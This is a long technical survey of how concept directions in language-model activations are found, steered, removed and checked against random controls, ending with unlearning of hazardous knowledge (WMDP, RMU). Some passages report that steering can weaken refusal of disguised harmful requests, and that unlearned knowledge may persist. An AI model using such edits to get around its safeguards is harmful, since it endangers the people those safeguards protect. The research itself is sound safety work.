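In 2023, researchers tested a set of directions on classification, steering and removal. They used the model Llama-2-7b-chat and the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of short scenarios with a label for the more pleasant one. They computed directions at each layer from half of about 13,700 training examples, then asked three questions:

1. **Classification:** in a new pair, does the more pleasant scenario have the higher reading along the direction?
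2. **Steering:** when the model continues the first part of a scenario, does a sentiment classifier rate the text as more positive with the direction added than with it subtracted?
3. **Removal:** after subtracting each activation's component along the direction, can a new classifier, trained on the other half of the examples, still find the more pleasant scenario?

Logistic regression was the best classifier, with an accuracy of about 83%. The activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", which needs no training data, reached about 78%. Random directions reached about 60% in later layers. Most directions could steer the text, but in later layers the logistic regression direction was clearly worse at steering than the others.

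Removing either the logistic regression direction or the "Love" minus "Hate" direction made no visible difference to the new classifier. Only two of these directions did well on this test: the difference in means, which has a theoretical guarantee for this purpose, and the first principal component of the differences within pairs.

The researchers suspect that logistic regression relied on spurious correlations that help classification but don't affect later layers. However, they gave all vectors the same length in the steering test. The text stayed about as fluent as before at every layer except the first, so a longer logistic regression vector might have closed some of the gap.

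### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* compares more methods on far more concepts. It uses two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from automatically generated descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses that include it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The detection test also has harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense.

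In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions while a method pushes it toward the concept. Besides rating how well each answer includes the concept, the judging model rates its relevance to the instruction and its fluency, also from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a fluent and helpful answer that ignores the concept gets nothing. For each concept and method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, and used the best one on five others. This is fairer than giving all vectors the same length, though two methods at their best strengths may still differ in how much of the concept they add.

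The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Source of the direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Responses with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Weights of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | Dictionary | 0.695 | 0.165 |
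| SAE latent, chosen by training AUROC | Dictionary and labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | Training to make the concept responses likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| PCA | First component of activations with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The top three methods detect concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differ by more than a factor of five. Within a single SAE dictionary, using labels to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

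ReFT-r1 (rank-one representation finetuning) learns a single vector w for both reading and editing activations. It reads the concept from an activation h as max(0, hᵀw). During training, it adds w to the activations, scaled by the average of the k highest readings in the text, and adjusts w so that the model is more likely to write the concept responses. An L1 penalty keeps readings outside the top k near zero. The supervised steering vector is also trained on the model's output but scored worst of all, so this kind of training isn't enough by itself.

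Increasing the steering strength made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction. At any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating, so the choice of strength doesn't explain its lead. The difference in means had a smaller lead over SAE latents. It won 59% of direct comparisons, counting ties as half, and scored 0.158 at layer 31 of the 9B model, compared with 0.140 for SAE latents.

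The positive and negative training examples also differ in writing style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive ones and Gemma wrote the negative ones. The difference between their means includes this style difference, which is unrelated to the concepts. A classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.914. The high detection scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well these methods find concepts in other text.

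### Why a good detector can steer badly

Let δ be the difference between the two class means, and suppose the activations vary around both means with the same covariance Σ. If this variation is normally distributed, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Suppose the concept changes only the first of two neurons, so that δ = (1, 0). Within each class, each neuron has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Then w is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second neuron doesn't depend on the concept, but it shares much of the first neuron's noise, so subtracting 0.9 times its activation removes much of that noise from the reading. With equally common classes, reading along δ identifies the class correctly 69% of the time, compared with 87% along w.

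As in the earlier example with an oblique cue, the best direction for reading is a poor one for steering. Adding δ raises the first neuron by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the probe's vector, (1, −0.9), raises the first by the same amount but also lowers the second by 0.9. If the probe's vector were scaled to the length of δ, it would raise the first neuron by less than δ does and still lower the second.

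The example also reproduces the removal result. A new classifier can still reach 60% accuracy after we remove the probe's direction, but a linear classifier can do no better than chance after we remove δ.

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, describes a probe's weights as filtering the signal instead of representing it. The idea comes from brain imaging work by Haufe and colleagues (2014). Their formula for recovering the signal's direction is Cov(h, y) / Var(y), where y is the label. For a yes/no label, this equals the difference in means.

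The difference in means includes anything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, not just the concept. If texts with the concept are also longer, adding the vector may lengthen the reply. In the earlier example with the bracket cue, the vector pointed along the neuron that mixes signal and cue.

Steering can also fail for other reasons. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether seven models would answer trivia questions wrongly. The best AUROC for each model was between 0.58 and 0.73. They then steered the models at six strengths, which corrected none of the wrong answers.

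The steering vector was already a difference in means, computed from the leading principal components, so the gap between a probe's weights and the class means doesn't explain this failure. Roy and colleagues added the vector at only one layer and one token, which may have been too little. Steering along a general correctness direction also can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Choosing latents by their effects

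A latent's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, so it describes the encoder. But steering uses the decoder direction, whose effect may be different. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore suggest choosing latents by what they do to the output:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
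2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly.
3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest among all possible next tokens. The output score is its probability p, multiplied by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V the size of the vocabulary.

Computing an output score takes one run per latent and no labelled examples. One latent with a high output score promoted words such as "hair", and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Another latent responded to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it weakly had no effect, and steering with it strongly made the model repeat "school". Latents that respond to particular words were common in early layers and latents that promote particular words were common in later ones, but few latents did both.

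Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and discarded latents with low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as *AxBench* reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, as reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
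| ReFT-r1, as reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The filtered latents come close to ReFT-r1 at layer 20 and pass it at layer 31. The filter accounts for most of the improvement over the original SAE score at layer 20, but only a quarter of it at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rest of the improvement at layer 31 may be due to the different sample of instructions or an inconsistent judge.

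When a latent has a low output score, filtering also removes its concept from the SAE average, but the averages for the other methods still include that concept. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method. A fair comparison would score difference in means and ReFT-r1 on only the remaining concepts, with the same judge.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to concepts by finding those whose activity best predicted the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the clamping strength for each. On several forums, clamping these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights, had done in *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

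This result has a similar limitation, because the pipeline keeps only concepts for which the SAE has a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on the original ones, so they were probably easier. But ratings for including the concept rose more for SAE latents than for prompting, nearly closing the gap between the two methods on that measure. Easier concepts therefore don't explain the whole improvement in SAE steering.

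Selecting latents by output score made only a modest difference here. Input labels were enough to find latents with the right effect, although choosing latents by training AUROC had failed in *AxBench*. The later experiment differed from *AxBench* in its concepts, tuning and use of clamping, so we can't tell which change mattered.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) points to another problem with selecting single latents. It reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. An SAE often splits a concept among several latents, and latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction can steer about as well as the top-ranked ones.

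### One latent against a difference in means

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared steering with single latents to steering with the mean difference between activations on prompts with and without an instruction. The mean difference succeeded at making the model write JSON 98% of the time, compared with 44% for the best latent. The mean difference also did better on lowercase text (96% to 92%), but the best latent did better on uppercase text (82% to 66%). The two methods were about equal at making the model answer in ten other languages.

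The latent that worked best for uppercase text was described as "rules and conditions in user agreements". The two lowercase latents also had descriptions unrelated to lowercase writing. Someone choosing latents by their descriptions, as in SHIFT, would have passed over all three.

For arithmetic word problems, Xie reduced the strength as the model wrote. At step t it was

α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ.

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength falls from 400 to 25 after two steps and below 1 after eight. At a constant high strength, the model just repeated "Since". The table gives the percentage of problems where the correct number appeared anywhere in the answer. For comparison, Xie added a single opening word to the prompt instead of steering.

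| Test and model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Opening word | SAE latent | Opening word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 5.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 ("If") | 18.9 | 18.4 ("Since") |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 22.4 | 58.7 | 58.2 ("First") | 52.2 | 51.6 ("to") |
| SVAMP, Gemma 2 9B | 64.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 ("First") | 70.8 | 68.3 ("to") |

In most cases, each vector did about as well as one opening word. The gap between the mean difference and the latent therefore seems to depend on which way of starting an answer suits the test, and isn't good evidence that one direction represents mathematical reasoning better than the other. Giving the model eight worked examples helped more than any vector.

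### What else changes

The ratings for relevance and fluency can't show whether a steered model has become more flattering or changed its political answers. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for such changes on 17 datasets. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on harmfulness, bias or hallucination (making things up), and measured the side effects as

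entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − original score)²),

over the datasets for all other behaviours. An improvement of ten points and a decline of ten points count equally.

Social behaviours, such as flattery and trying to prolong a conversation, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Some side effects differed between models. For example, steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning.

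The next table shows the improvement in the target behaviour divided by the entanglement. A negative number means that the target behaviour got worse.

| Method | Direction and how it is used | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means, removed at all layers | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| ACE | Difference in means, removed at one layer with a constant added back | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
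| CAA | Difference in means from multiple-choice prompts, added at one layer | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| PCA | First principal component, added at one layer | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| LAT | First component of pair differences, added at several layers | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

No method is best in every case. The first three methods all use differences in means, yet their ratios for bias in Qwen are 6.76, 2.09 and −0.05. So how researchers collect the examples and apply the vector can matter as much as the kind of direction. A high ratio can also come from an edit that does very little. LAT has the best ratios for bias in Gemma and Qwen, but the improvement is small.

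Siu and colleagues normally rejected directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt resembles the target inputs. For harmfulness, this kept the full effect and reduced side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold.

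### Side effects of equal edits

Side effects can be studied more closely in images, because a vision model can represent a whole image as one vector, with no need to choose among tokens. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed a concept by subtracting the component along its direction, then measured collateral damage, the loss of accuracy on images that never had the concept. The tasks included classifying faces by gender after removing other attributes, such as smiling, and classifying skin lesions.

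These photos have no counterparts that differ only in the concept, so they can't show how completely an edit removed it. To test this, Zaigrajew and colleagues added watermarks that mislead a classifier and measured how much of the harm remained after the edit, on a scale from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). The table gives damage in percentage points for the vision model DINOv2 and watermark results for another model, SigLIP. The "AUROC weights" method weights each coordinate by how well it detects the concept.

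| Direction | Damage: faces | Damage: skin lesions | Watermark harm left: first pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 15.3 | 9.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| The same, from SAE latents | 16.2 | 9.52 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Difference in medians | 14.8 | 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| The same, from SAE latents | 7.42 | 2.28 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
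| AUROC weights | 0.62 | 6.13 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| The same, from SAE latents | 0.01 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

On faces, the difference in means did far more damage than the linear classifier's direction. This is probably because many attributes are more common in one gender, so the difference in means for such an attribute also includes gender. But the classifier's direction also left much more of the watermark's harm in place. In the two-neuron example, activations within a class vary only about a tenth as much along the probe's direction as along δ, so removing the probe's direction changes them less. The classifier's direction may therefore do less damage partly because it makes a weaker edit.

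Detection scores wouldn't have shown the difference in damage. The difference in means and the AUROC weights both had an AUROC of 0.83 on faces, but steering with the difference in means caused 15.3 points of damage, while steering with the AUROC weights caused 0.62.

The SAE rows fit the algebra of bases well. Averaging is linear, so decoding a difference in means computed from latents gives the difference between the mean reconstructions. This differs from the ordinary difference in means only by reconstruction error, and the damage hardly changes. Medians and AUROC weights are computed separately for each coordinate, so their results can depend on the basis, and the damage is lower with SAE latents.

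However, the SAE versions also removed less of the watermark's harm. With AUROC weights on SAE latents, the vectors for different facial attributes were almost identical, so damage of 0.01 points doesn't indicate a precise edit. Without a comparison at equal levels of removal, we can't tell whether the SAE helped.

One comparison outside language models favours a sparse dictionary when the procedure works on selected coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) rotates pairs of coordinates to correct a neural network that simulates fluids. The same procedure improved one component of the velocity by 4.1% with the network's own coordinates, 16.0% with PCA and 26.1% with SAE latents.

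### Prompts unlike the training examples

Earlier studies of transfer, including one by Tan and colleagues in 2024, mostly asked whether a vector's intended effect carries over to new prompts. A vector can pass that test and still have side effects that appear only on the new prompts. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested for this with vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

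- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability.
- **Control specificity:** it still refuses harmful requests like those used to build the vector.
- **Robust specificity:** it still refuses them when someone disguises the request.

Researchers built steering vectors for four models using five methods, including difference in means, a linear probe and ReFT-r1. Most vectors reduced unnecessary refusals on both familiar and new test sets. The models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusal of plainly harmful requests. Safety on disguised harmful requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though the researchers designed the vectors to preserve refusal.

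On Qwen 2.5 7B, difference in means, the probe and ReFT-r1 each raised compliance with harmless requests by ten percentage points on the familiar test set, while safety on disguised requests fell by 16, 14 and 18 points respectively. The three methods thus had similar losses in safety for the same gain in compliance, although their steering scores in *AxBench* were very different.

Goyal and Daumé found that disguised harmful requests had activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages the model to answer one kind also encourages it to answer the other. They showed this closeness in a plot of only the first two principal components, so the two kinds could still be separated in other dimensions. They left SAE latents out of the experiment because of their mixed record in steering, so it is still unknown whether a latent could use such a separation.

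## Random directions and random dictionaries as controls

A random basis contains no information about concepts. If an edit or a readout works as well with random directions as with learned ones, the learning can't be the reason it works. But random directions can also do badly for reasons unrelated to concepts, usually because they change the activation much less, so a fair control has to resemble the learned directions in everything except what they represent.

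### What a control has to match

Let u be a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely (an isotropic vector), and let v be any fixed direction of length 1. Choose coordinates so that v is the first axis. The overlap u·v is then the first entry of u. The squares of all d entries add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same expected value, so

E[(u·v)²] = 1/d.

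The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, which is 0.00024 for d = 4,096. A typical cosine is the square root of that, 1/64 or about 0.016, which is an angle of 89 degrees. Small random subspaces are almost as far apart. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) puts the average angle between them at 88.7 degrees in a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions.

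A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional activation space contains, on average, k/d of an activation's squared length. For 12 dimensions out of 4,096, that is 0.3%, while the top 12 principal components may contain most of the variance. Deleting either subspace removes 12 dimensions, but deleting the principal components can change the activations far more.

| Operation | What the control should match | Reason |
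|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | Its length, and the variance of activations along it | The model may hardly react to a push along a direction in which activations hardly vary |
| Deleting or scrambling a subspace | The number of dimensions and the variance inside them | An almost empty subspace has little to delete |
| Ablating latents | Their number, how often they fire and how strongly | Zeroing a latent that is already zero changes nothing |
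| Picking the best of many directions | The number of candidates and the labels | The best of many random directions can fit the labels by chance |

Ablating random latents in the SHIFT experiment had no effect, but ablating latents that seldom fire on biographies would have no effect, regardless of what they represent.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave in general after finetuning on a narrow task. Adding the persona subspace to an ordinary model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. Deleting the subspace from a finetuned model removed 36.0% of the misalignment, compared with −1.6% for a random subspace with as many dimensions. The deletion control is weaker than the addition control, because the random subspace probably contained much less of the activation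 than the persona subspace did.

### Scrambling parts of the residual stream

A much larger experiment has the same weakness. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) tested ten chat models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, scrambling one part of the residual stream at a time while each model generated text.

The division into parts starts from the prediction direction. Each token in a model's vocabulary has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. The token with the highest score is the prediction. If the model is about to write "Paris", the prediction direction is the vector for "Paris". Guda splits an activation as follows:

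1. **P** is the component along the prediction direction, which differs between prompts.
2. **D** is the component along the leading principal components of what remains, computed across prompts.
3. **S** is the component along the next group of principal components.
4. **F** is everything else, about 99% of the dimensions or more. Its own leading components are called F-topK.

D, S and F are all at right angles to the prediction direction, so when Guda describes D as the part "closest" to the prediction, this only means that D has the most variance after P is removed.

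Guda scrambled a part by applying a fixed random rotation to its coordinates at about 70% of the model's depth, each time the model produced a token. The rotation changes the part's direction but not its length. Rotating D just once, in an early layer, had little effect because in most models later layers turned it back to within two degrees of its original direction.

The prompts were 80 sentences, such as the opening of a story. The table compares the output with what the model wrote without scrambling. A frame shift means the model gave a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of the next part of the story. The average for the random subspace comes from Guda's own summary of the work.

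| Scrambled part | Dimensions | First token that differs (average, from 0) | Frame shift | Same kind of response, other content | Equivalent response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.2 | 42.3% | 49.9% | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 5.6 | 8.8% | 77.1% | 10.1% | 4.0% |
| F-topK | 33–51 | 6.5 | 6.5% | 72.3% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| Random | 12 | 22.9 | 1.5% | 29.2% | 67.2% | 2.1% |

In one example, Llama 8B continued a story about a spacecraft. When D was scrambled, it began by offering to continue the story and remarking on the missing context. When S was scrambled, it repeated its first 31 tokens word for word before the story changed.

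The random subspace matches D only in its number of dimensions. Randomly rotating a vector c moves it by an average squared distance of 2‖c‖², so scrambling 12 uniformly random dimensions out of 4,096 moves the activation by about 8% of its length. F-topK contains 23% to 31% of F's squared length, so scrambling it moves F by roughly 70% to 80% of its length. The random control may therefore diverge late mostly because the edit is small. Guda acknowledges that the control is not "a pure null", but for the opposite reason, which is that random subspaces sometimes overlap with meaningful directions.

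Size probably doesn't explain everything, though. In another of Guda's experiments, shuffling F's coordinates and flipping their signs at random moved F by about 1.4 times its length. At the same depth, this changed the first token for 83% of prompts, but only 17% of outputs changed in mode or stance. The much higher figure for D, 42%, suggests that its directions have a particular role in setting the kind of response. The comparison is rough, because Guda shuffled only once per output and used different prompts.

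The role of the prediction direction itself is doubtful. Guda emphasizes that it lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance, but this is close to what chance would give. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically lies about 89 degrees from any one direction and 87 degrees from a 12-dimensional subspace. Guda also didn't repeat the decomposition with a random direction or another token's direction in place of the prediction direction. The scrambling results are better evidence about high-variance directions than about closeness to the prediction.

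This single-author preprint covers one depth and 80 prompts. A check of the response-type labels found agreement on 14 of 15 outputs. The timing results don't depend on those labels, and D diverged before S on average in all ten models. But in the largest model, scrambling S changed the first token more often than scrambling D did (36% vs. 29%).

### How far a push can go before the output changes

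Researchers can also push an activation further and further along a direction and record when the model's predictions change. This test needs no labels. The theory of superposition suggests that a model that stores concepts in overlapping directions can suppress small errors, so a push spread over thousands of concepts should have less effect than an equally long push concentrated on a few.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, seemed to confirm this in GPT-2 Small. When they turned a real activation toward a random one, the output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat region they call a plateau. Pushing toward the activation of another text changed the output sooner than pushing toward a random activation. They gave their random activations the mean and covariance of real ones because isotropic directions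 had too little effect to be a good baseline.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this test. If x is the original activation and t the target, the edited activation is

x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt,

so the push also erases part of x. They replaced t − x with the difference between two activations unrelated to x. Differences between two real activations then had nearly the same average effect as differences between two random ones with the right covariance. Real activations should have the sparse structure that superposition predicts, and the random ones lack it, so most of the apparent evidence for that structure disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the result about directions.

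Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction. When Lee and Heimersheim compared against covariance-matched random directions instead, the reconstruction errors were no longer unusually harmful, although how closely the two effects matched varied by layer.

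Whether the directions of individual latents have more effect than random directions depends on the control. Latents from every SAE had more effect than isotropic random directions. Compared with covariance-matched random directions, latents from some SAEs had more effect and latents from others had less, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity. Latents from SAEs with fewer active latents per token had larger effects. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output did no better than ordinary ones, although they might be expected to find the most influential directions.

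*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from latents, copying some statistical and geometric properties of real combinations, but the results lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. So an activation is more than an arbitrary collection of latents. Plateaus don't prove superposition, since any model that answers correctly despite small variations in its input should have something like them.

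### Dictionaries that can't learn

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended random controls to whole dictionaries. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three versions that keep one component random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
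- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows averages over three training runs for one type of SAE, with about 160 active latents per token. The probing columns give the accuracy of probes that use one or five latents, where chance is 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether an edit changes one fact about a city and leaves others alone.

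| Version | Variance explained | Probing: one latent | Five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict which texts activate it. The predictions had an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

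If a dictionary of random directions scores nearly as well as a learned one, the score doesn't show that the learned dictionary found the model's concepts. The score may reflect something that any large dictionary provides. For example, among 73,728 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept has a cosine similarity with it of about √(2 ln 73,728 / 2,304) ≈ 0.10, nearly five times the typical value, and the labels help the probe find that direction. Random sets of latents may have reproduced causal subspaces for a similar reason.

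Korznikov and colleagues checked this directly for reconstruction, using synthetic data with 3,200 known concepts. When some concepts were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

On Gemma, no single random baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, so the results support a weaker claim than the headline that random baselines match trained SAEs. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. Across several layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

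An edit that does nothing gets an editing score of about 0.5, as in *MIB*, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than no edit. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, all versions, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. Their scores were similar there because none of the dictionaries edited well.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that start, about 30 times the typical overlap by chance. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers that maximum to 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so a small learned component seems to be enough for these tests.

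### SAEs on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals, and in another they randomized everything except the token embeddings. They also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

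In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. But latents in the randomized models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, even in later layers, whereas the trained model's latents responded to a wider range of tokens as depth increased. A latent that detects a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even in a model that has learned nothing.

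In defence of SAEs, Heap and colleagues point out that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and that a random network may preserve this structure. If it does, an SAE could be describing the random network correctly. They also cite two studies in which trained models clearly beat random ones, one on one-layer transformers and one on chess-playing models. In their own tests, small randomized models also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as model size increased.

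Another defence is that latents may be meaningful in groups even if single ones aren't. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the best frozen baselines trailed trained SAEs by only 3% to 8% on probes with five latents. But five is a small group, and on layer 12 of Gemma the gap was larger with five latents than with one. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

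None of these dictionary comparisons includes a distribution shift. A shift could favour the learned dictionary, because a random latent that fits the training labels by chance may not fit the labels on new data. Running the frozen baselines on the jailbreaks and translations used to evaluate SAE probes would test this.

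## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove one body of knowledge from a model, such as expert virology, and keep everything else. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted texts would cost far too much, so unlearning methods alter the trained model. They choose their directions in very different ways. One standard method uses a random direction as its target, although random directions usually serve as controls. This variety should make unlearning a good test of whether the basis matters, but the methods also differ in what they edit and when, which makes the effect of the basis harder to isolate.

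### Measuring what a model has forgotten

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the set covers knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is part of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

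Researchers mostly use MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, to measure what a model keeps after unlearning. An average over all subjects can hide damage to those closely related to the unlearned topic. When Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity, the overall MMLU score hardly fell, but the scores for virology and computer security fell a great deal.

The last measure is persistence, or whether the knowledge stays gone after further training. The most informative test is to train the model on some facts about the topic and ask it about others. If accuracy also recovers on the others, the model probably still contained them. Part of a recovery can come from better guessing, though, such as picking the longest option. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined cybersecurity questions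 on which accuracy rose again. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of them, compared with 14% of the rest.

### RMU and its random target

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method associated with WMDP, picks a layer and a random vector u, then trains the model to minimize

L = E_hazardous ‖h − c·u‖² + α · E_ordinary ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is a token's activation at that layer and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. The first term pulls activations on hazardous text toward the fixed vector c·u, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text at their original values. The number c sets how far away the target is, and α sets the weight of the second term.

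In an early version of the method, Li and colleagues pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in a meaningful direction, from expert to novice. They computed this direction by subtracting the activation on "You are an expert at" a topic from the activation on "You are a novice at" it. In the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, this lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, but accuracy on MMLU only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

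A meaningless target can work because the aim is to destroy information. If training succeeded completely, every token of hazardous text would have the same activation, c·u, and later layers couldn't tell one question from another. Any fixed vector would do this, but a random one barely overlaps with any particular concept, so it's unlikely to push the model toward another topic.

In practice, the activation may still contain the original content. Suppose training only adds c·u at right angles to an activation of length 50. The next layer normalizes the sum, so the content's influence depends on its share of the total length. With c = 200, that share is 50/√(50² + 200²), or 24%. In a deeper layer where the activation has length 200, the same c leaves 71%. A fixed c therefore has less effect in layers with longer activations. To correct for this, a variant called Adaptive-RMU sets the target's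 length in proportion to the original activation's length.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) suggest that an RMU model works partly by detecting hazardous text and then adding a large vector that drowns out the rest of the residual stream. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports Arditi and Chughtai's finding that a single direction accounts for a significant part of RMU's effect and that much of the knowledge is still present in the model.

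The scores can also make RMU look more effective than it is. After Farrell and colleagues applied it to a small Gemma model, the model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. A model that always picks the same letter scores close to chance regardless of how much knowledge it retains.

### Clamping SAE latents

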